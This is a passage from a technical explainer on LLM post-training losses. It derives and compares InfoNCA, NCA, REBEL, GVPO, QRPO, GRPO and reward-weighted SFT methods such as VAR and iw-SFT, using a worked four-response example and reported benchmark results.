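$$L_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[\, q_i \log \sigma(s_i) + \tfrac{1}{K} \log \sigma(-s_i) \,\Big]$$

The first term raises a response's log-ratio and the second lowers it. They balance when *s*ᵢ = log(*Kq*ᵢ), so each response has its own stopping point.

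| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial push, InfoNCA | +0.39 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Initial push, NCA | +0.20 | −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Log-ratio where NCA's push stops | +0.95 | −0.05 | −1.05 | −2.05 |

At the start of training, NCA's pushes are half the size of InfoNCA's. Later, if all the log-ratios fall together, NCA pushes them back up, which InfoNCA does not do. The best response always has a target share of at least 1/*K*, so the log-ratio at which NCA stops pushing it is never below zero. NCA can do this because it estimates *Z*(*x*) instead of cancelling it. The estimate is the average of e^(*r*/α) over the available responses, which is crude when there are only four.

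Chen and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with all four responses per prompt. For evaluation, they used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, and the original version of AlpacaEval. People also compared the models' MT-Bench answers with the DPO model's.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human preference over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | 6.45 | 85.2 | – |
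| DPO, best against a random other | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best against each of the other three | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA has the best automatic scores. The human results do not show a clear difference between it and DPO with three pairs, because the top three figures differ by at most about four judgements out of 160. Using four responses instead of two raised the average score across both losses and both benchmarks from 81.9 to 83.5 on a 100-point scale.

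These experiments used a default α of 0.01 and ratings out of ten, so a response rated half a point above the others gets almost all of the target probability. The results are therefore better evidence about contrasting the best response with all the others at once than about teaching the policy fine differences in reward.

NCA's advantage was much clearer in reasoning, where Chen and colleagues trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5 over eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks before this training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. A larger Mixtral model averaged 56.3 before training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. In the same runs, the probability of preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA. This is consistent with the falling probability causing the worse answers, but doesn't prove it.

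InfoNCA depended heavily on the reference model. When Chen and colleagues removed it from the loss by replacing the log-ratios with plain log-probabilities, the MT-Bench score dropped from 7.63 to 4.65, well below the starting model's. Adding an SFT term brought the score back up to 7.15.

### One framework, several distances

Sun and colleagues describe a family of such losses in their framework, Reward-aware Preference Optimization. Each loss is a distance between the list of log-ratios and the list of rewards multiplied by a scale η. For two responses, one choice of distance is the KL divergence between two coin flips, where the target coin lands heads with probability σ(η(*r*₁ − *r*₂)) and the policy's coin with probability σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂). The other is half the squared difference between η(*r*₁ − *r*₂) and *s*₁ − *s*₂.

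Several familiar methods come from replacing the true reward gap with a constant:

| Distance | Target gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Infinite | DPO |
| KL | Fixed, from the chance that a label is correct | cDPO, which allows for mislabeled pairs |
| Squared | Always ½ | IPO |
| Squared | The actual reward gap | Direct regression on rewards |

With an infinite gap, the target probability that the first response wins is 1, and the divergence reduces to −log σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂), the DPO loss, so DPO never stops pushing the two scores apart. IPO stops at a gap of ½, but it uses the same gap for A against B as for A against D. With the actual rewards and η at 1, the target gaps are 1 for A against B and 3 for A against D, so if A scores 1.5 points above B, training moves their scores closer together.

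Both distances extend to *K* responses. The KL version compares a softmax of rewards with a softmax of log-ratios:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \,(\log q_i - \log p_i)$$

The terms in *q* log *q* don't depend on the policy, so with η = 1/α this gives exactly the same updates as InfoNCA. The squared version first subtracts from each value the average of the other *K* − 1, which removes *Z*(*x*):

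$$D_{\text{LOO}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{s}_k - \hat{r}_k)^2, \qquad \hat{s}_k = s_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} s_j$$

Here *r̂* is the same calculation with ηr in place of *s*. With η = 1, *r̂* for A is 2 minus the average of 1, 0 and −1, which leaves 2. For B it is 1 minus the average of 2, 0 and −1, or 0.67. For C and D it is −0.67 and −2.

### Deriving a reinforcement learning update from a squared loss

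REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, samples a response from the current policy and moves the parameters along the gradient of the response's log-probability, scaled by its reward. On average, these updates follow the gradient of the expected reward. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the rewards of the others. Sun and colleagues show that the squared distance gives the same update as RLOO when the responses are sampled from the current policy and η is 1.

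1. To include the KL penalty, RLOO subtracts the log-ratio from the reward, giving each response a net reward of *r*ₖ − *s*ₖ.
2. It then subtracts the average net reward of the other responses. The result is called the advantage:

$$A_k = (r_k - s_k) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}(r_j - s_j) = \hat{r}_k - \hat{s}_k$$

The other responses are independent of response *k*, so the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged and only reduces noise.

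3. In the squared distance, *s*ₖ appears in its own term and, with a factor of −1/(*K* − 1), in every other term. Because the differences *ŝ* − *r̂* sum to zero over the list, the derivative simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{LOO}}}{\partial s_k} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(\hat{s}_k - \hat{r}_k) = -\frac{K}{K-1}\,A_k$$

4. Gradient descent on the loss therefore moves the parameters along the sum of *A*ₖ∇log π(*y*ₖ|*x*), which is the RLOO update. The remaining constants only change the size of the step.

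At the start every log-ratio is zero, so the advantages are just the reward terms from before.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +2.00 | +0.67 | −0.67 | −2.00 |
| InfoNCA | +0.39 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.22 |

The overall sizes matter little, since the learning rate can make up for them, but the proportions differ. RLOO raises B, and it lowers D as strongly as it raises A. B's rise would be temporary, because as the policy learns to write A more often, the average net reward climbs past B's, and B falls back towards the same final value that InfoNCA aims for.

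RLOO also reacts much more than InfoNCA to an extreme reward. If D's reward were −10, RLOO's pushes would become +5, +3.67, +2.33 and −11, so RLOO would push C up strongly just because D was terrible. InfoNCA's pushes would barely change, at +0.42, −0.01, −0.16 and −0.25, because it can never push a response down by more than the share the policy currently gives it.

That limit may explain why the KL distance did better than the squared distance in NVIDIA's experiments. With stored pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model, the KL version beat the starting model's answers 69.1% of the time, close to DPO's 70.5%, and the squared version beat them 63.3% of the time. With fresh samples and a 70-billion-parameter model, the KL version won 85.7% of the time and RLOO 78.5%, and several RLOO runs crashed. With fresh samples at 8 billion parameters, the two were nearly level, at 78.6% and 77.9%. The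 70-billion results come from single runs, and the KL version had an extra setting to tune. Using four stored responses instead of two made no significant difference with either distance.

### Regression on fresh samples

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, arrived at squared regression from the reinforcement learning side. They wanted to do without two parts of PPO: the value network, a second large model that predicts rewards, and clipping, which cuts off large updates. Each round of REBEL samples two responses per prompt and minimises

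$$L_{\text{REBEL}} = \big[(s_1 - s_2) - (r_1 - r_2)\big]^2$$

The log-ratios are relative to the policy at the start of the round, and the new policy becomes the reference for the next round. If the fit is perfect, each round multiplies every response's probability by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. Gao and colleagues also show that solving the regression approximately, with one step of a standard least-squares method, gives the natural policy gradient, an established reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy's output can move in one step.

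The REBEL paper compares its method with an iterative version of DPO that ran the same loop but used only which response had the higher reward. On Reddit summaries at 1.4 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human one 55.1% of the time for REBEL, 47.2% for iterative DPO and 51.7% for PPO. At 2.8 billion parameters, the rates were 70.2%, 63.1% and 67.4%. This is fairly clean evidence that using the size of the reward gap helps, though REBEL's policies had also moved slightly further from the reference model.

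In a chat experiment, REBEL and DPO were each used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of five responses from the starting model. REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3, compared with 44.9 for DPO. A second round of REBEL raised its win rate to 50.0 but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 34.5 to 30.4.

REBEL uses pairs, but summing its loss over every pair in a list gives the same loss as the leave-one-out distance, apart from a constant factor. This is because, for any *K* numbers, the squared differences over all pairs add up to *K* times the sum of the squared distances from the average. In the example, before training, the six squared reward gaps sum to 20 and the four squared distances from the average sum to 5.

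Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *GVPO++*, use the distances from the average directly:

$$L_{\text{GVPO}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[(s_k - \bar{s}) - (r_k - \bar{r})\big]^2$$

They start from the fact that *Z*(*x*) cancels whenever the weights on a prompt's responses sum to zero. They prove that the loss has a single best policy, the exact solution to the KL-regularised goal. The proof holds wherever the responses come from, as long as every response the reference model could write has some chance of appearing. They contrast this with DPO, whose loss can have several minimisers.

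The guarantee applies to a loss averaged over all possible responses, where the missing constant is determined because probabilities must sum to one. With only A, B, C and D, adding the same amount to all four log-ratios does not change the loss. Training on a short list can therefore lower the probability of every response in it, as with InfoNCA.

According to their theory, if each round uses the previous policy as its reference, *n* rounds with penalty β amount to one optimisation with penalty β/*n* relative to the original model. A high β can therefore keep the change in each round small while still allowing the policy to move far from the original model over many rounds.

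### Making the constant computable

All the methods that cancel *Z*(*x*) need at least two responses to a prompt. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, fit one response at a time by making *Z*(*x*) computable. *Z*(*x*) is the average of e^(*r*/β) over the reference model's responses, so it depends only on how their rewards are distributed. When β is small, a few very high rewards dominate the average, which makes estimating it by sampling impractical. Matrenok et al. calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples with normally distributed rewards and a β of 0.1.

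Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to that prompt that score no higher. Whatever the original rewards looked like, their quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (ties aside), and the average becomes a simple integral:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big), \qquad L_{\text{QRPO}} = \big[\,r_q - \beta \log Z - s\,\big]^2$$

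When β is 0.1, β log *Z* is about 0.77, so responses above the 77th percentile should become more probable than under the reference model, and all others less probable. The policy should produce a top response about ten times as often as the reference model does, and a median one about a fifteenth as often. Because each response has a fixed target, two good responses can both become more probable.

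Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods and chose the best by validation. The first four rows show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last shows the percentage of LeetCode test cases passed.

| Model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
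| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO was first or tied for first throughout. REBEL did no better than DPO, which is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' results. One difference is that these runs used a fixed reference model and data collected in advance, while REBEL's gains on summaries came from fresh samples in every round.

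Finer reward information also probably doesn't explain why QRPO won. On Magpie-Air, QRPO estimated each quantile from a single reference response, so the estimate could only be 0 or 1. The responses in that dataset came from a stronger model, and most of them probably had an estimate of 1. Fixed individual targets may have mattered more than precise rewards. The rewards did help reduce length bias. The reward model had been designed to ignore length, and the policies from QRPO and REBEL favored long responses much less than those from DPO and SimPO, which were trained only on which response had won.

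### GRPO already uses every sample

Some reinforcement learning methods have kept the whole list all along. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's mathematics models, is a version of PPO without the value network. DeepSeek later used it to train R1. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each one's advantage from the group's own rewards:

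$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

In the example, the standard deviation is 1.12 and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are RLOO's initial pushes multiplied by 0.67, a factor that differs from prompt to prompt. Rewards of 2, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 would produce the same advantages, so GRPO keeps the relative gaps within a prompt but discards their absolute size. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. *RePO* (2025) tries to fix this by reusing stored responses from earlier in training.

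GRPO then maximises a clipped objective, here in the form that appears in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025):

$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The ratio ρ is a response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Many implementations apply it token by token. With ε at 0.2, A stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and D stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

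Several papers from 2026 rewrite GRPO as a contrast between good and bad responses. When answers are simply right or wrong, and *m* of the *K* responses are right and *n* wrong, the unclipped gradient is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{right}} \nabla \log \pi(y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{wrong}} \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) points out that the bracket is an average over all right-wrong pairs, and that each pair contributes the same difference of gradients as in DPO. The two methods differ only in the positive weight they give each pair. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a pairwise form that includes clipping. With one right answer and one wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this to explain a report that groups of two can match groups of 16, although hard prompts still need larger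 groups because two samples will often both be wrong.

The equivalence holds, but it is fairly weak, because any set of pushes that sums to zero, including those from RLOO, InfoNCA and the squared losses, can be split into pairs of one rising and one falling response. The important difference is how each method weights the pairs. DPO reduces a pair's weight as the policy learns to separate it, while unclipped GRPO gives every right-wrong pair in a group the same weight. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that GRPO's objective doesn't necessarily improve how the current policy ranks right answers against wrong ones. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) responds to a similar concern by adding a DPO-style loss over the pairs in each group, leaving out near ties.

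### What still separates the two

If these losses can produce the same updates as reinforcement learning, the remaining differences lie in how developers run them.

| Method | Responses | Limit on the update | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, QRPO | Usually stored | Push fades near the target | Built into the target |
| REBEL, GVPO | Usually fresh each round | Push fades near the target | Built into the target |
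| RLOO | Fresh for every update | None beyond the penalty | Subtracted from the reward |
| GRPO | Fresh each round, often reused | Clipping | Separate term in the objective |

A policy gradient is an average over responses sampled from the current policy, so it is correct only for fresh samples. Once the policy has changed, the algorithm has to reweight older responses by the ratio ρ. This ratio is a product over tokens, so it can become extreme. If each of 100 tokens becomes 2% more probable, the response's ratio is 7.2. Clipping keeps such ratios from destabilising training but biases the gradient. In one common setup, with a single update per batch, all the ratios equal 1 and clipping does nothing. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) assumes this setup in its analysis.

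Regression needs no such ratio, because the right log-ratio for a response is the same wherever the response came from. Zhang and colleagues credit this for GVPO's results on five mathematics benchmarks, where it raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 35.0 to 52.0. GRPO reached 46.7, and the best of the other methods reached 49.3. But GVPO also drops the division by the standard deviation and handles the KL penalty differently, so the comparison can't show which change helped. The source of the data also still matters with regression. Gao and colleagues' guarantee covers only policies whose responses also appear in the training data, and it weakens as those responses become rarer in the data.

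The methods also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. RLOO and the squared losses weigh the log-ratio directly against the reward, so they stop pushing D down once its probability has fallen far enough. GRPO computes its advantages from the rewards alone and uses a separate penalty term to pull the policy back. It divides the rewards, but not the penalty, by the rewards' standard deviation, so the penalty is in effect weaker on prompts where the rewards are close together. If small gaps are mostly noise, the penalty should be stronger on those prompts.

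Researchers disagree about whether to call all of these methods reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues present REBEL as a reinforcement learning algorithm. Sun and colleagues write that their online method does not train the policy with reinforcement learning, although its update is the same as RLOO's when it uses the squared distance. Matrenok and colleagues distinguish "policy fitting", which includes DPO, REBEL and QRPO, from the "policy improvement" of PPO and GRPO, but note that both have the same reinforcement learning goal.

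In practice, RLOO differs from a regression on stored responses because changes to the policy affect what RLOO trains on next. Suppose training makes D a hundred times less likely. RLOO will then sample D a hundredth as often and update on whatever the policy writes instead, including new mistakes. The regression will keep fitting D in every pass over the data, and its data will never include the new mistakes.

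## How does reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning work?

Reward-weighted SFT has the same target as InfoNCA and the squared losses, the optimal policy π\*, but trains the model to imitate responses. If developers could sample from π\*, they would only need to run SFT on its responses. Instead, they can sample from the reference model and weight each response to correct for the difference between the two models. The weights are all positive in the basic form and never negative in the other versions described here.

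### Deriving the weights

The derivation starts from the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the trained one.

1. Split the divergence into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log \pi^*(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

Training cannot change the first part, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average log-probability of π\*'s responses, which is SFT on samples from π\*.

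2. Replace the average over π\* with an average over the reference model. A response that π\* writes three times as often as the reference model must count three times:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log \pi(y \mid x)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

3. Insert the exact solution for π\*. The reference model's probability cancels, and the ratio becomes exp(*r*/β)/*Z*(*x*):

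$$L_{\text{RW}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)} \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

With several responses per prompt, developers can estimate *Z*(*x*) from those responses, as NCA does. Dividing the resulting weights by the number of responses makes them sum to one. In the running example, this gives 0.64 for A, 0.24 for B, 0.09 for C and 0.03 for D, which are the same as InfoNCA's targets.

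If all responses to a prompt share the same estimate of *Z*(*x*), an error in that estimate changes how much the prompt counts in training, but not which policy is best for that prompt.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, trace reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning to 1997 work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton that applied expectation-maximisation to reinforcement learning. The procedure alternates between weighting the actions tried so far by their rewards and refitting the policy to the weighted actions. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal used the idea for robot control in 2007, under the name reward-weighted regression.

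Advantage-weighted regression, from 2019, replaces the reward with the advantage, which is the reward minus the policy's expected reward in that situation. The subtraction matters when nothing else normalises the weights. Suppose another prompt has four responses that each score three points higher than A, B, C and D. With beta at 1, their raw weights exp(*r*) would be about 20 times as large, so this prompt would dominate training even though the reward gaps between its responses are the same. Subtracting each prompt's average reward removes the imbalance, and so does dividing by *Z*(*x*).

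### How many responses count

Beta determines how unequal the weights are. Effective sample size puts a number on this:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is the number of responses whose plain average would be roughly as noisy as the weighted average. It equals the list size when all the weights are equal, and 1 when one response has all the weight.

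| Beta | A | B | C | D | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

SFT on every sample and rejection-sampling fine-tuning are therefore limiting cases of the same method. At a beta of 0.25, training still needs a forward and backward pass for all four responses, but nearly all of the gradient comes from A. Developers who want a beta that low might as well drop the other three responses and use the computation for more prompts.

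For a long list with normally distributed rewards, the effective share of the list is exp(−σ²/β²), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This share is about 37% when β equals σ and about 2% when β is half of σ.

### Why the worst response still goes up

Each training step pushes all four responses up, A by 0.64 and D by 0.03. D's probability can fall only because probabilities sum to one. If a model could write only these four responses, each with a probability of 0.25, the net push on each would be its weight minus its current probability. These net pushes equal InfoNCA's initial pushes, which raise only A.

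A real model can write countless texts that aren't on the list. If D has 100 tokens and a total log-probability of −90, the amount to subtract is practically zero, so the net effect is to raise D's probability, and the increase comes from texts outside the list.

The derivation still holds on average. Over a very large sample from the reference model, responses like D get weights far below the average and lose probability to responses like A. With only one short list of responses per prompt, whether this happens depends on how the model generalises from one response to another. In the ORPO experiments, training the model to imitate good responses also made bad ones more likely.

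### Spreading probability or concentrating it

Maximising the usual RLHF objective also minimises a KL divergence, as the derivation of the optimal policy showed, but with the two policies in the opposite order, KL(π‖π\*). A perfectly flexible model would learn π\* with either order, but the order affects the result when the model can't match π\* exactly.

Suppose π\* writes a brief answer 49.5% of the time, a detailed one 49.5% of the time and an awkward mixture 1% of the time. A limited model can either write all three equally often, or write brief answers 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time.

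| | KL(π\*‖π), reward-weighted SFT | KL(π‖π\*), usual RLHF goal |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Almost always brief | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Reward-weighted SFT favors the even spread. Its divergence is an average over the optimal policy's responses, half of which are detailed answers that the brief model hardly ever writes. The RLHF divergence is an average over the model's own responses, so it penalizes a model only slightly for neglecting detailed answers but heavily for writing awkward mixtures a third of the time. Reward-weighted SFT therefore tends to preserve variety but allow some poor responses.

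### VAR: a recent version for language models

*RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li et al., 2025) applies this loss to language models as Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR). VAR keeps the weights positive because a loss with negative weights has no lower bound and can make training unstable.

They trained ten Llama and Qwen models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on OffsetBias, a set of about 8,500 preference examples. They avoided the HH training data because reward models often scored its rejected responses above the chosen ones. The table gives average rewards on the HH test prompts for some of the models, trained either from the pretrained model or after SFT.

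| Model | Pretrained | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.9 | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.3 | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.7 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.2 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36.6 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 69.2 |

VAR beat DPO on all ten models without prior SFT and on nine of ten with it. The comparison without SFT gives VAR an advantage because its loss also trains the model to answer questions, while DPO is meant for models that SFT has already trained to do so. After SFT, the gap on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model shrinks to 0.3 points.

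The same reward model supplied both the training weights and the test scores, a circularity that win rates judged by GPT-4o avoid. When training started from Llama models that had already gone through RLHF, VAR's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers 62% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 74% at 3 billion and 71% at 8 billion, compared with 29%, 66% and 49% for DPO. VAR's answers were about as long as the SFT model's, while DPO's were roughly twice as long, so length does not explain VAR's higher win rates.

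DPO may have been poorly tuned. Du and colleagues used learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ for both methods, which are normal for SFT but about ten times the rates in many DPO recipes. DPO's validation reward began to fall early in training, and on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SFT followed by DPO scored lower than DPO alone.

The comparison with GRPO covers two models. On Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO scored 68.2 and VAR 67.3. On Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO needed SFT first to train stably and then scored 60.3, compared with 61.5 for VAR alone. An epoch took about three hours with GRPO and about 40 minutes with VAR. VAR's speed is an advantage, but GRPO's score on the Llama model looks weak, since SFT followed by ordinary DPO reached 69.0.

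A second set of experiments used 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score across four knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks was 61.8 before training, 57.4 after DPO and 68.4 after VAR. DPO had a slightly higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (8.7% to VAR's 8.3%), but VAR led on Arena-Hard (10.8% to 8.6%).

These runs provide little evidence about using the whole list, because VAR trained only on the highest-scoring of each prompt's four responses. The weights could therefore only make some prompts count more than others, not rank responses to the same prompt. The benchmark results also don't include plain SFT on those same responses, so they don't show how much the weights contributed.

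### Estimating Z from other prompts' responses

With only one response per prompt, VAR can't estimate *Z*(*x*) from a list. It uses the other responses in the training batch, although they answer other prompts. For a batch of *B* prompts and responses, the estimate is

$$\hat{Z}(x_i) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp\!\big(r(x_i, y_j)/\beta\big)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)$$

The reward model scores every response in the batch as an answer to every prompt in the batch, so a batch of eight needs 64 scores. Du and colleagues compute these scores before training. During training, the only major addition to SFT is a forward pass through the reference model. In one comparison, an epoch took 37 minutes, against 28 for SFT and 32 for DPO.

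The formula multiplies each term by the reference model's probability. This would be right if the responses were spread evenly over all possible texts, which is what Du and colleagues assume. But one of the eight responses was written for this prompt and the other seven were not. A recipe is a very unlikely reply to a question about fuel tanks, so the prompt's own response supplies nearly the whole sum. If the borrowed terms are negligible, the weight becomes

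$$\frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\hat{Z}(x_i)} \approx \frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\frac{1}{B}\exp(r_i/\beta)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)} = \frac{B}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

The reward has cancelled out of the weight. Suppose A and D appear in separate batches, with average per-token probabilities of 0.37 and 0.41. Each batch also contains seven borrowed responses, each with a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.007. With beta at 1, A's weight is about 22 and D's is about 18, although A should count 20 times as much as D.

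How closely the published runs resemble this example depends on beta and on how the code scales the probabilities. But changing how the estimate was made hardly affected the results. Raising the batch size from two to eight moved the benchmark average from 67.5 to 68.4, and replacing the borrowed responses with eight fresh samples from the reference model gave 68.3. Du and colleagues see this as evidence that the estimate is robust, but the scores would also be similar if the weights had little effect on these benchmarks. They also show that the estimate varies less in larger batches, though it could still be wrong.

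Training on several responses per prompt avoids the problem because the responses share one estimate, so the rewards set their relative weights exactly as intended.

### When another model wrote the responses

The derivation also assumes that the training responses are sampled from the reference model. The VAR experiments violated this assumption because models of very different sizes all trained on the same OffsetBias responses.

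If the responses come from another distribution μ, the loss moves the policy towards μ(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*/β), rescaled to sum to one. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a similar result for weights equal to the reward, with negative rewards set to zero, where the model learns to mimic the data distribution tilted towards high rewards.

Suppose the reference model generates A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a stronger model generates them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With beta at 1, the correct target gives A a probability of 0.43. Training on the stronger model's responses with the same weights gives A a probability of 0.74. In that case, beta controls how far the policy moves from the stronger model, and nothing in the loss keeps the policy near the reference model.

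This can help when the writers are better than the reference model, and it may explain part of VAR's success on pretrained models. An exact correction would multiply each weight by π_ref/μ, which requires knowing how likely the writer was to produce that response. Developers can't compute that probability for human writers or for most closed models.

Sampling fresh responses from the current policy causes a different mismatch, because each round of weighting starts from a policy that has already moved away from the SFT model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* uses a single objective to balance staying close to the SFT model against staying close to the current policy. The resulting loss is also a weighted SFT loss, and it outperformed RLHF and online preference learning on a range of benchmarks.

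### Weighting by how far the policy has moved

Qin and Springenberg reach weighted SFT by another route, which begins with the expected reward and no KL penalty. Written as an average over the reference model's responses, the expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, R(x,y)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(x,y)\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

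The inequality holds for non-negative rewards, because any positive number *z* is at least 1 + log *z*. If *R* is 1 for the responses a filter keeps and 0 for the rest, the right-hand side is the SFT objective on the filtered data, up to a constant factor. Filtered SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact when the policy equals the reference model and becomes looser as the policy moves away.

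Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound by multiplying each kept response's log-probability by *q*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*), where *q* is a slightly older copy of the policy. Responses that have become more likely during training therefore count more.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. A reference policy that pulls each equally often gets twice as many successes from the right lever, so a policy trained with SFT on those successes pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and earns an average reward of 5/6.

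With importance weights, the odds of pulling right keep growing with each refit. After the first fit, the policy is 4/3 times as likely to pull right as the reference policy and 2/3 times as likely to pull left, so each example of pulling right gets twice the weight of an example of pulling left. Refitting raises the odds from 2:1 to 4:1, then to 8:1, moving the policy toward always pulling right. This approximates sampling from the improved policy and filtering again, without collecting new data. With few examples, repeated refitting can also converge on a response that became likely by accident, so Qin and Springenberg limit how extreme the weights can get.

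Another proposal, for data with quality scores, is to repeat better examples. With thresholds at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, A would appear three times, B twice, C once and D not at all. In a simulated kitchen task, a robot policy scored 45.6 after fine-tuning on filtered data, 58.2 when the better examples were repeated, and 61.8 when importance weights were also added.

In their language model experiment, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. They couldn't compute the probabilities of the model that wrote the traces, so they used their starting model as the reference. The fine-tuned model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 64.1%, compared with 60.6% for plain SFT.

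Tests by other groups have been less favourable. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that iw-SFT behaved much like its own method during training but ended with lower performance. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), Zhu, Su and colleagues found that iw-SFT scored slightly below plain SFT on medical questions (33.0 against 33.4) and on code (25.7 against 26.4). The medical run took 8.3 hours with iw-SFT and half an hour with plain SFT.

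### Anchoring a self-reinforcing loss

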